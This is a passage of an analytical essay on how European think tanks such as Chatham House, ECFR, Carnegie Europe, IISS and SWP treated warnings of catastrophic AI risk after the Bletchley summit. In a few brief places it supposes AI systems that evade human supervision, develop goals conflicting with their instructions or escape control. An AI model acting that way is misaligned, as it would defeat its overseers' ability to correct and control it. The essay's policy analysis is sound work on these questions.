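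On 29 September she published *Can Britain write the AI rulebook?* (2023) in *The World Today*, the institute's magazine. She opened with a fair account of the summit's two concerns, misuse and loss of control. But the question in her title was about Britain, and she answered that it should take on "a problem-solving role" in governing AI. According to Chatham House's events listing, her programme also ran panels with Microsoft and the trade body techUK at both the Labour and Conservative conferences, under the title "Does AI offer a new global role for Britain?"

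### Believers, sceptics and diplomats

On 26 October Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech, and Chatham House published a three-minute comment the same day, *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). At about the same time, O'Sullivan told an audience, in almost the same words as one line of the comment, that most of the world does not fit into the American, Chinese and European blocs. This suggests that she or her programme wrote the comment.

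After a neutral sentence on the same two concerns, the author attributed nearly every opinion about the danger to other people. The government was worried about new bioweapons, and "others" about disinformation or AI that evades human supervision. "Some" were sceptical, because those giving the warnings had not explained how these things would happen in practice and because the warnings drew attention away from jobs and discrimination. A third group saw the summit as a chance, "regardless of broader disagreements", to get the major powers and AI companies to slow down and coordinate.

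The author did not say who had the better case. Readers could check the sceptics' first complaint against the government's discussion paper from that month, which described two routes to losing control of AI, though the author may not have seen it before writing the comment. The rest of the comment follows the third group, for whom it hardly matters who is right.

It is a good assessment of diplomacy. The EU can influence technology companies everywhere because they want access to its market, and China can do so by selling cheap digital infrastructure to developing countries. Britain would have to rely on its ability to bring people together and set an example. The author considered several existing bodies that a new regime might copy. The IAEA was under strain and had the advantage of inspecting very specific materials, a milder version of Afina and Lewis's objection. The International Civil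 Aviation Organization checks the rules that each state enforces and certifies the states that meet its standards. A few countries could follow that model by agreeing on minimum standards for AI and then restricting trade in AI with everyone else.

This was the only option with a real penalty, but it is hard to reconcile with another of the author's aims, giving more say to the Global South and other countries without advanced AI. Those countries would be the most likely to be left out of the club. The author preferred a gentler outcome, in which Britain's new institute might become an independent body of experts, similar to the UN's climate panel, that tells governments how fast AI is developing and how large the risks are. The author admitted that critics consider the climate panel slow and that nobody has to follow its advice.

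Under the comment's tests of success, the summit should produce a shared understanding of the major risks, help governments that know too little about AI, and find a host for the next meeting, either another AI power or a partnership that included poorer countries. Bletchley did well on these tests. The governments there backed a scientific review under Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits, as Cuéllar (2023) noted in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*. By 2026 the summits had reached the Global South, but the New Delhi declaration left out catastrophic harm. A series of summits can therefore do well on the comment's diplomatic tests while the danger that prompted the series drops off the agenda.

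This is why the comment counts as restatement. It treats the warning as the occasion for a summit and then discusses what the summit could do for international cooperation and for Britain, ending with Britain as "a leader in the conversation". This approach is defensible, because a foreign-policy institute has no special standing to settle a scientific dispute, and a panel of experts is useful whether the believers or the sceptics turn out to be right. But the comment also lists, without choosing between them, options whose merits depend on who is right, such as whether to include every country or move quickly, and whether to seek wide support or write rules strict enough to matter. A slow and inclusive process would do little harm if AI systems are unlikely to escape human control for decades, but a small group of countries with strict rules would be better if that could happen in a few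 years. The comment comes closest to adoption when it says that frontier AI "potentially presents risks to everyone", but it uses this as a reason for inviting more participants to the summit.

Chatham House kept to this angle through the summit. A second comment, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, presented Sunak's decision to invite China as a sign that he wanted Britain to lead on global AI governance. Liz Truss, his predecessor, had urged him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead. The 3 November episode of the institute's podcast, *Independent Thinking* (2023), featured O'Sullivan, a colleague and the *Financial Times*'s Whitehall editor.

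*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford, also considered what Britain stood to gain, and found considerable advantages in leading on AI safety and no obvious downsides. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, addressed the danger directly. It gave "rogue AI" its own heading and described how more capable systems might develop goals that conflict with their instructions.

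### Bengio and Bennett at Chatham House

A week before the summit, O'Sullivan chaired a public discussion for the institute's members. According to Chatham House's transcript, she told them that the institute was not a technological research centre but did "see technology as fundamentally geopolitical". She nevertheless began by asking Yoshua Bengio what a frontier risk looks like in practice and why ordinary people should care, a question the comment had not addressed.

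Bengio had signed the extinction statement in May, but he did not mention extinction here. He started with misuse. AI systems were not yet as good as the best human programmers, but they might be within a few years, and attackers could then use them to break into computer networks. Designing toxic chemicals with AI was already very easy, he said. He also worried about damage to the financial system, democracy and the job market. He discussed loss of control last and connected it to many of the other risks, saying that nobody knew how to build an AI system that would reliably behave as its makers intended and that companies were too busy competing to put safety first.

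Bengio proposed modest remedies because he thought treaties would take too long. He wanted governments to make companies register their largest models, to have the power to withdraw an unsafe model's licence, and to track computing power, the bottleneck that Afina and Lewis had set aside four months earlier. By his count, only three companies could make the necessary chips, so a government could delay a sale of 20,000 of them until it had investigated the buyer. He doubted that anyone could order companies to spend 30% of their effort on safety, but thought that stronger legal liability could "scare them into doing it".

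Bengio also saw bringing more countries into AI diplomacy as a way to reduce the danger, whereas the comment treats it mainly as a matter of fairness and influence. If one country controlled the most powerful AI, he argued, the world would have a "single point of failure". A populist American government, for example, might use the technology for its own political or military benefit. He thought agreements among more countries would make this less likely.

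Francine Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". Her colleagues Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, had already asked the government for a broader definition of AI safety. Bennett said that Bengio had made "a very good case" for taking frontier risks seriously, but she objected that algorithms already affected people's lives and that British regulators probably could not yet oversee the ones in their own fields. She thought governments knew how to fix this and should do so.

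The two agreed on the need for more capable regulators, outside scrutiny of AI systems and a voice for countries that do not build the technology. When O'Sullivan asked whether everyday and frontier risks needed separate processes, Bennett said they were "very intertwined", since understanding the models better would help with both. This is true of testing, but less so of Bengio's plan to monitor large chip purchases, which could reveal who is training a giant model but would do nothing about an unfair lending algorithm. Bengio admitted that frontier risk was "only part of the picture". A regulator with a small staff would still have to decide which risks to work on first.

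The other panellists were more interested in everyday harms and benefits. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, wanted to talk about what would go wrong "before the killer robots turn up". She gave the example of a 14-year-old who said his school had wrongly suspected that ChatGPT had written his essay. Jean Innes, who ran the Alan Turing Institute, feared that worry about risk would stop people from using AI. Katie O'Donovan of Google said that thinking in existential terms made people forget the laws and institutions they already had, and gave British electoral law as an example. Innes disagreed, saying that campaigns could now test personalised messages on vast numbers of voters.

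The audience asked sharper questions. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether anyone could measure the harm that AI systems might do. Bengio replied that for many of the harms that come from AI failing to follow human norms, the answer was "a big no". Meg Davis, a professor at Warwick, asked about criticism that the "frontier AI" framing suited the companies. Kleinman agreed that the companies lobbied constantly, and added that rules would let them say they had done everything asked of them. Joyce Hakmeh, a Chatham House researcher, asked what the proposed safety institute would add to existing initiatives. Bengio, who had spent two years leading a working group at the Global Partnership on AI, answered that no international organisation had yet put safety on its agenda.

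Christopher Townsend, who introduced himself as a private citizen, came closest to the sceptics' complaint in the comment when he said that regulators stop planes from falling out of the sky and asked what the big risk was with AI. Bennett rejected the premise, noting that the rules for cars cover emissions and parking as well as crashes. Bengio answered by citing terrorists and national security. This was a sensible choice for a foreign-policy audience, but it meant that the members heard specific reasons to worry about misuse and only a general one to worry about losing control of an AI system. Nobody at the event described step by step how that might happen.

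### Nine essays, seven months later

In June 2024 Chatham House published a much longer work, Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*. It grew out of a request to the institute's network of experts for their big questions about AI. Alex Krasodomski, who worked on technology at Chatham House, edited the collection and wrote the introduction, the first of its nine essays. The other nine authors were guests, so the choice of authors and subjects is better evidence of the institute's priorities than any single essay.

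In his introduction, Krasodomski attributed doubts about humanity's survival to "AI prophets" and wrote that "headline-grabbing warnings of the existential risks of AI have somewhat faded". He may have been right about the headlines, but he did not say whether the risks themselves had faded, and AI companies had signed safety commitments in Seoul only a month earlier. He was more concerned that democracies had gone back to writing rules and might leave authoritarian governments to develop state-backed AI.

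Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote the essay closest to the Bletchley agenda. He examined a proposal for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to share costs none could meet alone. The new laboratory would need its own data centres and, if it studied frontier models, privileged access to AI companies' systems. Supporters hope it would produce what profit-seeking companies neglect, such as shared safety tests and tools for auditors, and give researchers an alternative to working for those companies.

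Jones gave at least as much space to the difficulties. AI safety depends on engineering, values and how people use a system, and some risks appear only after release. The laboratory would probably not control the most capable models, so it would rely on companies for information and learn of new dangers late. If companies gave it copies of their models, the copies might spread before anyone had tested them properly. America and China might not cooperate. Jones thought the idea credible for parts of safety research but warned that it might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". He could have added that a laboratory which trained its own leading models to keep up would be joining the race. His essay lists catastrophic accidents alongside harms such as lost jobs and racial stereotypes, and he wanted safety research to cover them all, much as Bennett had.

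Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European non-profit, was the only contributor to attack the warning directly. He wrote that most fears about AI were "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated" and helped a few large companies tighten their hold on the technology. He wanted governments to support open-source AI, which outsiders can inspect and adapt. Bengio had also warned the October audience about concentrated power, but he supported licences, which Tarkowski thought would benefit the biggest companies. Tarkowski's point about incentives was reasonable, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. He did not address the problem that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it.

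Two essays discussed existential risk mainly as a public fear. Brandon Jackson of the Public AI Network listed fear of extinction alongside job losses and the Post Office computer scandal as reasons for Britain's gloom about technology. To counter this, he proposed a "British AI Corporation", modelled on the BBC, which would start with about £250 million and build products that people trusted. Mira Lane and Stacey King, both directors at Google, mentioned "existential fears among individuals" and made the broad prediction that the future would fall somewhere between machine dominance and utopia. They called for governments, companies and researchers to cooperate on standards and share data.

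The remaining four contributors wrote about other subjects:

- **Thomas Schneider**, a Swiss official, explained the Council of Europe's new AI treaty, whose negotiations he had chaired. He called the long-term risks "still uncertain" and compared AI to engines, which governments regulate mostly through the machines they power. This works less well for a model that is dangerous before anyone builds it into a product.
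- **Kathleen Siminyu**, a researcher on African languages, argued for AI that local communities build themselves. In one test ChatGPT had scored zero at translation involving Zulu. She did mention extinction, but of the Māori language.
- **Arthur Gwagwa**, of Utrecht University, warned of digital colonialism. He objected to European regulation as well as to American and Chinese technology, and wanted global rules to draw on *ubuntu*, an African ethic of community and the common good.
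- **Micaela Mantegna**, a lawyer, offered a grid for deciding what to automate, according to how complex a decision is, how much it affects people and whether they need an explanation. A film recommendation passes and a court verdict fails. The grid covers decisions that people choose to hand over, but not an AI system that exceeds its instructions.

None of the nine essays takes catastrophic risk as its main subject. Funding from Google Search does not explain this well, since several contributors attacked large technology companies and the head of Google DeepMind had himself signed the extinction statement. The foreword by Bronwen Maddox, Chatham House's director, offers a better explanation. She began with Bletchley but focused on Sunak's interview with Elon Musk, in which an elected leader questioned a businessman as if the businessman had the answers. She wanted the institute to study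 how governments and technology companies share power, and most of the essays fit that aim. Chatham House did not publish a plan for an AI crisis until 2026.

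## ECFR, Carnegie Europe and the charge of hype

ECFR seems to have published nothing about frontier risk, whereas Chatham House at least questioned Bengio about it in public. Web and news searches in late 2026 paired ECFR's name with Bletchley, existential risk, AGI, superintelligence, loss of control and Mythos, and with four of its writers: Giorgos Verdi, José Ignacio Torreblanca, Anthony Dworkin and Mark Leonard, its director. They found no text about AI and extinction. The searches did not include the search page on ECFR's website, so they could have missed a short commentary or a podcast remark, though probably not a long paper.

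ECFR wrote a good deal about AI but said nothing about the warning. In June 2021 it published a study of AI's geopolitical implications for a committee of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *European Council on Foreign Relations warns of geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence*. ECFR was therefore already treating AI as a matter of power between states two years before the extinction statement, and did not adopt that approach to avoid the subject.

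### The dangers ECFR wrote about

Torreblanca and Verdi wrote ECFR's *Control-Alt-Deliver*, a plan for making the EU a technological power, in autumn 2024, a year after Bletchley. They thought the EU had three dilemmas: it wants to innovate but also uphold its values, to import technology without depending on the seller, and to have other countries copy its rules when fewer of them are willing to. The main rival in the brief is China. China had built digital networks in Africa and Latin America while Europe "dozed", and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. Europe buys 71% of its gallium and 45% of its germanium from China.

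Among other remedies, Torreblanca and Verdi proposed "Tech Clubs" of friendly countries that would coordinate export controls and share intelligence about disruption to supply chains. Such clubs could also exchange warnings about dangerous AI models. The pair came closest to discussing AI safety when they mentioned President Biden's executive order on AI, which set standards to protect Americans from AI risks. They saw Republicans' desire to withdraw the order as another sign that Europe should not rely on American politics.

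ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) credits the Paris summit of February 2025 with broadening the conversation to work and culture, but does not ask what had happened to the Bletchley agenda, though the summit was an obvious occasion to do so. It identifies a patchwork of national rules as the main problem, and recommends investing in data centres, removing barriers to growth and cooperating with middle powers such as Brazil, India and Japan. ECFR's *Back to the future*, published in April 2025, prioritises open-source AI, faster permits for data centres and a secure supply of American chips, which Europe might obtain by promising to keep its best chipmaking machines out of China.

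By the end of 2025, ECFR's main worry about technology had shifted from China to the United States. *Get over your X*, by Verdi, opens with an imagined scenario set in November 2026, in which President Trump gives himself the power to limit or shut down American cloud services, AI applications and military software for foreign users. His order names Europe's digital rules and taxes as threats. American companies then cut Romanian prosecutors off from their email, and chip orders for Europe's new data centres are put on hold.

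Verdi cited two precedents for this. During talks about minerals, American officials had threatened to switch off Ukraine's Starlink satellite service, and the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to American digital services after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Verdi blamed Biden as well as Trump, because Biden had limited the number of AI chips that many EU countries could import.

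His remedy was a "EuroStack", a set of European satellites, chips, cloud services and AI models just large enough to protect Europe from blackmail. He expected the data centres planned by the Commission and France to provide only 2% of the world's AI computing power by 2027. He wanted the EU's share to reach 5% within five years and 10% within ten. He also wanted much of the EU's AI funding to go to open-source models, but did not consider what Europe should do if one proved dangerous after release.

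Events soon supported Verdi's main point. The American order that froze Anthropic's best models came on 12 June 2026, five months before the date in his scenario, and applied to everyone who was not an American national. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), politicians as different as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for European AI. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears.

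Verdi deserves credit for foreseeing this, but in his scenario AI is simply a valuable product, like natural gas, and Washington cuts Europe off to win a quarrel over taxes and fines. He leaves out that Washington would also have a security reason to restrict a model that can break into computer systems, and that this reason would remain even if the two sides settled every trade dispute. The more dangerous the best models become, the less likely America is to share them freely. ECFR could therefore have reached the subject of catastrophic misuse from its own main concern.

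ECFR has used the word "existential" about technology, but not about catastrophic risk from AI. The description of its podcast episode *Conquering the cyber sphere* calls Europe's digital transformation and sovereignty "a question of existential importance". Torreblanca now leads a project on defending the EU from "technological coercion" and has also written about disinformation and about political interference through X, Elon Musk's social network.

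A small staff and a crowded agenda probably explain some of the silence. Verdi led ECFR's research on technology until he left for a group that campaigns against monopolies, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Giorgos Verdi*. While still at ECFR, he wrote *The EU's AI strategy* for ELIAMEP, a Greek foreign-policy institute. The paper treats AI as a problem of competitiveness, with too little funding and too many barriers inside the single market. Play Podcasts' *Mark Leonard's World in 30 Minutes* lists ten episodes of ECFR's weekly podcast from April to early June 2026, when there was a war on. Three of the titles mention Iran and none mentions AI, though titles are weak evidence of what the episodes covered.

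### Csernatoni on power and disruption

Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the American Carnegie Endowment, responded to the warning through Raluca Csernatoni, its researcher on European defence and new technologies. She was suspicious of it but did not quite reject it. In *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Csernatoni (2024) divided the stories people tell about AI into two kinds. In narratives of power, AI is the prize in an unavoidable race between states and companies. In narratives of disruption, AI breaks with everything that came before and leads to either prosperity or catastrophe, sometimes because the models escape human control.

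Csernatoni argued that both kinds make a transformation seem inevitable, which affects policy even if the prediction is wrong. A story about AI influences which projects get funded, which rules governments write and what the public will accept, so it can help bring about the future it describes. For example, a defence minister who believes that an arms race has started will pay for weapons that help start one. Large companies, governments and expert communities have the most influence over these stories, so she wanted readers to ask who benefits from each one.

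The question is useful, but she went too far when she wrote that debunking such narratives is imperative "whether they are true or false". Analysts can study who benefits from a true claim, but they cannot debunk it. If an AI system could escape human control, a minister would need to know that before considering who profits from the news.

Her treatment of extinction has the same difficulty. She remarked, with plain unease, that it was "now uncontroversial" to think AI might cause human extinction. Her best evidence that the idea had reached the top of European politics was a September 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full. In the same speech von der Leyen praised AI as "accessible, powerful and adaptable" for civilian and military uses, so she was using both kinds of narrative at once. As a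 first step towards "demystifying" the fear of extinction, Csernatoni called for more concrete evidence about it, much as Afina and Lewis had. In doing so, she conceded that the question was open.

Csernatoni was fairer than most critics of hype because she examined her own side in the same way. She wrote that the EU's talk of technological sovereignty was also a narrative of power, and she saw little evidence that the EU could live up to it. Private investors had put $47.4 billion into American AI in 2022. One of the EU's main research programmes had allocated €1.5 billion to AI for the three years to 2020, and another had added €2.5 billion for 2021–27. Comparing private money with public money overstates the American lead somewhat, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. She concluded that the EU would have to match its rhetoric with significant funding.

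A year later she was more willing to treat sovereignty as a goal. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) called for more investment, European digital infrastructure and rules for AI with civilian and military uses, to secure technological sovereignty. In the text published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), she described AI as "a geopolitical game changer", a phrase she would have classed as a narrative of power in her earlier paper. Her main worry was now that the EU was loosening its rules and weakening democratic oversight in the process. The change was one of emphasis, since she had also wanted proper funding and strong rules in 2024.

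Her scepticism did not represent Carnegie as a whole. Cuéllar, then the Endowment's president, had welcomed the Bletchley summit as the start of a long effort to balance risk management with innovation. The Endowment later relaunched one of its podcasts by interviewing Nate Soares, who runs an American non-profit that studies AI risk. Soares argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone within our lifetimes and that America, China and other countries should act together to stop it.

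### Hype and the machine-learning evidence

Csernatoni cited Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at Carnegie with a technical background in machine learning, for her claim that fear of superintelligence distorts policy. His *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) made a case that was more detailed than hers and easier to check.

He admitted that nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, but he doubted that it would come soon. The urgency came from a recent trend in which more data and computing power kept producing better AI systems, and he gave several reasons why the trend might stop. Developers could run out of good text to train on, and investors might become unwilling to fund the rising costs. The models still invented facts and handled unfamiliar events badly, and many computer scientists thought that fixing this would take fundamental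 breakthroughs. He also noted that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off.

These doubts were sensible in September 2023, but most have turned out to be weak. Investors kept funding AI, and the models kept improving at the pace that Bengio and colleagues measured. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities. Superintelligence has not arrived, but Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, found it plausible that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. O'Shaughnessy allowed that evidence might appear in future, so he could change his mind without contradicting what he wrote.

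He also compared the uncertainty about superintelligence to the uncertainty about whether China will invade Taiwan. He meant that policymakers are used to such questions but know much less about AI. The comparison does little to support his argument, because nobody can prove that an invasion will happen either, and security institutes study the risk without waiting for proof. They estimate how likely an invasion is, look for early signs and work out what governments could do.

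### Following the money

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats, made a blunter accusation in late 2025. Its unsigned article, *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the debate about extinction as largely the product of a well-funded network around effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with money and effort. The donors it names include Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader jailed for fraud. It says they put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study existential risk, and that this influenced research, public debate and political decisions.

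The article also criticizes the philosophy behind the funding. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. On these views, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could matter more than almost anything a government can do for people today. The foundation objects that this philosophy sets present needs aside for a hypothetical benefit and that most of the public does not share it.

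Much of the factual claim is right. These donors funded a large part of the field, and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the open letter of March 2023. But worrying about extinction does not require longtermism. Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so a government that cared only about its present citizens would have a strong reason to prevent it.

The article's main example of the network's influence, California's SB 1047, is also a poor one. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The donors' money may have helped to get it written, but OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have far more money, opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The article also treats the "continued absence of a dystopian superintelligence" as a reason for the public's loss of interest, though by its own account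 the alarming scenarios were set around 2030. It makes careless mistakes too, such as placing the Bletchley summit in London.

Other critics suspected the AI companies rather than the philanthropists. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), discussion of AI governance turned sharply towards existential risk after ChatGPT's release, partly because of the influence of American technology companies. To show how this could work, O'Shaughnessy cited Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which Altman proposed licences for future systems and avoided hard questions about the privacy and copyright problems of the products he was already selling.

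The donors and the companies wanted different things and took opposite sides on SB 1047, although people often treat these two accusations as one. The Naumann article itself reports that the big AI companies began arguing against regulation in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, saying that America had to reach AGI before China. If the companies had used fear of extinction mainly to get rules that suited them, they probably would not have given it up so easily.

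### Motives and evidence

A claim can serve someone's interest and still be true. Arms manufacturers profit from warnings about the Russian army, but Russia did invade Ukraine.

Motives matter when the evidence is mostly testimony. A foreign-policy analyst in 2023 could not check claims about machine learning and had to decide whom to trust, so it was reasonable to trust Altman less because he had a company to promote. It was less reasonable to consider only his motives. Bengio, a university professor, and Hinton, who had left Google that spring so that he could speak freely, both signed the extinction statement. They might have been wrong, but commercial interest is a poor explanation of why they signed it.

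Company executives' motives matter less once other people can run tests. The British government's AI Security Institute does not sell AI models, and its results on hacking and monitoring would be just as worrying if every executive had warned of risk in bad faith. A testing body also has an interest in finding that its subject is important. The remedy is to check its methods, which takes more work than looking up its donors but is much more informative.

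ECFR's own funding is open to the same objection. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, funded *Get over your X*, and Verdi went on to work for an anti-monopoly group. European cloud companies would also gain from the "Buy European" rules he recommended. Europe's dependence on American cloud services is still real, and neither Verdi's figures nor the warnings of catastrophe should be dismissed because of who funded them.

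### How much attention the warning deserves

The critics' better argument is that governments and institutes have limited time, money and political capital, and it would hold even if everyone involved were sincere. O'Shaughnessy wrote that in theory they could deal with both present harms and superintelligence, but in practice they often have to choose. He thought they should ask whether worry about superintelligence was taking resources from known problems, justifying costly policies or shutting people out of the debate.

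He cited the voluntary safety commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than the best then available and so largely excused the products companies were already bringing to market. He warned that a belief that superintelligence was near might push America into harsher restrictions on China, and that compulsory licences for training could hurt small companies and open-source developers. He also feared that treating AI as a national-security issue would move decisions into closed meetings that exclude civil-rights groups and poorer countries.

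AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, but that extreme positions, hopeful or fearful, were driving too much of the debate. They wanted the debate to focus on holding people accountable for AI rather than on abstractions such as AGI. This is hard to dispute as far as it goes, since dangerous models also require someone to be accountable.

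But nobody can decide how much attention a danger deserves without some view of how likely and how bad it is. O'Shaughnessy's case for putting superintelligence second depended on his technical doubts, and it has weakened along with them. He cited the White House commitments and called the models they covered "hypothetical", but companies have since released many models more powerful than any available in 2023. Rules written only for future systems can therefore become relevant within a year or two.

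Limited attention also justifies less than critics sometimes suggest. It could justify ECFR publishing five papers on dependence for every one on loss of control, but it is a much weaker reason for publishing none on loss of control. An institute can leave a subject to others if it has checked that they are working on it, but ECFR's publications show no sign that it had checked.

Some Europeans who take catastrophic risk seriously now reject the choice. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) address AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, loss of control and the loss of European sovereignty in one plan. Monika Schnitzer is an economist at LMU Munich, and the other contributors include Philippe Aghion, a 2025 Nobel laureate in economics. They argued that even if the world avoids the catastrophes, the wealth and leverage from powerful AI will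 by default end up outside Europe. This brings the subject within ECFR's usual concerns, and some of the remedies overlap. For instance, a European government that wanted to test frontier models itself would need some of the computing power that Verdi wanted the EU to build.

Some conflicts remain despite this overlap. Europe 2031, a scenario by technology-policy thinkers and investors, describes a Europe that loses access to frontier models and becomes an economic backwater. One contributor wrote in Semafor in July 2026 that his fellow writers feared this collapse but thought far worse outcomes were possible. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the scenario a "dystopian provocation". She objected above all to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms to get American models, including energy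 and permitting incentives for the big cloud companies.

She has a point about the price, since the companies will profit greatly if fear of falling behind leads European governments to subsidise American data centres. But her objection concerns who owns the technology, and European ownership would not by itself make it safe. A European company could lose control of a model trained on European chips in a European data centre, and the EuroStack plan does not address that risk.

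## IISS and SWP: advanced AI as a military and cyber question

IISS and SWP know far more about armed force and cyberattacks than ECFR does, so either might have examined catastrophic AI risk as a security threat. Searches in late 2026 found nothing from them about Bletchley, loss of control or extinction, but this is poor evidence that they wrote nothing on these subjects.

Nine searches for IISS's work on AI returned no pages from the institute's own website, although it had published on the subject there. Schrolle (2026), in *SWP-WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik*, a reading list for SWP's cyber researchers, links to an IISS article on AI from 13 May 2026. The searches probably missed other IISS texts too. The search for SWP was too narrow to settle much, since it paired the institute's name with Mythos and cyber security but never with Bletchley or extinction, in German or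 in English. IISS's response to the warnings can therefore only be recorded as "not found", the question remains open for SWP, and neither institute can yet be described as silent.

The AI texts that did turn up are still useful, because they show which older questions the two institutes attached AI to.

### Generative AI, nuclear judgement and copied models

The October–November 2023 issue of *Survival*, IISS's bimonthly strategy journal, was current during the Bletchley summit and included Steven Feldstein's *The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War* (2023). IISS advertised the article as a study of the uses and risks of generative AI. According to the article's summary, the technology's potential impact is enormous and the subject of "considerable speculation informed by few hard facts". Afina and Lewis had made a similar point in June. Feldstein, a scholar at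 the Carnegie Endowment, was a guest contributor. His article was probably not a reply to the summit, because journal articles take months to prepare.

By spring 2026 IISS's journal *Survival* was giving AI more space, with at least three pieces on it in the April–May issue. Nathan Orlando wrote about how human judgement has helped avert the use of nuclear weapons. The best-known case is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Anwar Mhajne argued that AI in combat hides human biases behind apparent neutrality and could push moral judgement aside. Paul Fraioli thought the most consuming difficulties with AI would be social and cultural.

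Orlando's subject overlaps with the 2023 warning, since an AI system that helped start a nuclear war would cause a catastrophe. But that danger comes from the weapons, and governments could remove it by keeping AI away from them. The signatories also worried about systems not connected to weapons. Fraioli came closest to ranking the risks, though the problem that takes up most of a government's time may not be the one that could do the most damage.

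The article on Schrolle's list, by Virpratap Vikram Singh, appeared in IISS's online series on cyber power. It concerns "distillation attacks" in the contest between America and China. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a company cheaply copy much of a rival's expensive work. It is a matter of great-power rivalry, as Singh's title presents it, but it also bears on catastrophic misuse, because whoever makes the copy decides which of the original's safeguards to keep.

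### Software law in Berlin

SWP's digital work in the same period was mostly about cyber security and Europe's reliance on America. In its second reading list of the year, SWP (2026) included its own review of cyber incidents in the EU and its own paper on making technology policy without, against or with Washington. The year's first list has a paper on European satellites. In November 2025, SWP (2025) had warned that Washington might one day use Europe's dependence on American cyber security companies as political leverage, much the same worry as Verdi's at ECFR.

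Mythos appears in the institute's work in June 2026, in *Cybersecurity Needs Secure Software* (Paulus, 2026), whose main argument is that the German government should make software companies pay for the harm their products cause. Cyberattacks cost German companies more than €200 billion in 2025, and many succeed only because of flaws that vendors could have fixed. Vendors have little reason to fix them because they want to sell quickly, buyers cannot judge how secure a product is, a scandal barely lowers the share price, and the law rarely punishes anyone.

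Alexandra Paulus proposed three legal tools. Safety law can keep insecure products off the market, and liability law lets injured people sue a vendor even if they have no contract with it. Neither usually covers software that customers rent over the internet, so she wanted separate security requirements for those services. She admitted that prices would rise and that American companies might leave the European market. She mentioned Mythos in one sentence, in a passage on open-source software, as an AI system that had found flaws in many open-source components.

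Her paper is about software law, so it would be unfair to fault her for not discussing loss of control. Her remedy would help against AI-assisted hacking, since no hacker, with or without AI, can exploit a flaw that has been removed. But it would help slowly, because the main provisions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's new law on secure digital products, apply only from December 2027, 20 months after Mythos appeared.

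Her case study is also relevant to advanced AI, though she did not make that connection. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and did an estimated $5.4 billion of damage. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike had skipped ordinary checks and released the update to all its Windows customers at once. An AI developer could cause a disaster in the same way, and Bengio had argued at Chatham House that stronger liability might frighten AI companies into taking safety seriously. SWP had therefore already written much of the legal argument for regulating frontier models.

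Other security institutes addressed frontier AI directly but briefly. Just before the Bletchley summit, the Azure Forum, an Irish institute, published Patrick Hinton's *The AI Safety Summit and Security* (2023). It described frontier AI as powerful models that could "proliferate widely and be misused", a description that uses the language of weapons control and covers only half of the summit's agenda. Two years later, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), discussed AGI in a separate panel within its chapter on mapping risks and recommended "responsible innovation" as a first step.

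### Geneva on agents that act alone

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that the Swiss government supports, trains diplomats and officers and does its own research. In April 2026 two of its staff published *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe 2026), a long paper on AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. The paper sought to assess these systems without hype. It found that most agents were still semi-autonomous, unreliable and in need of human supervision, but that armies and companies were racing to use them anyway for fear of falling behind.

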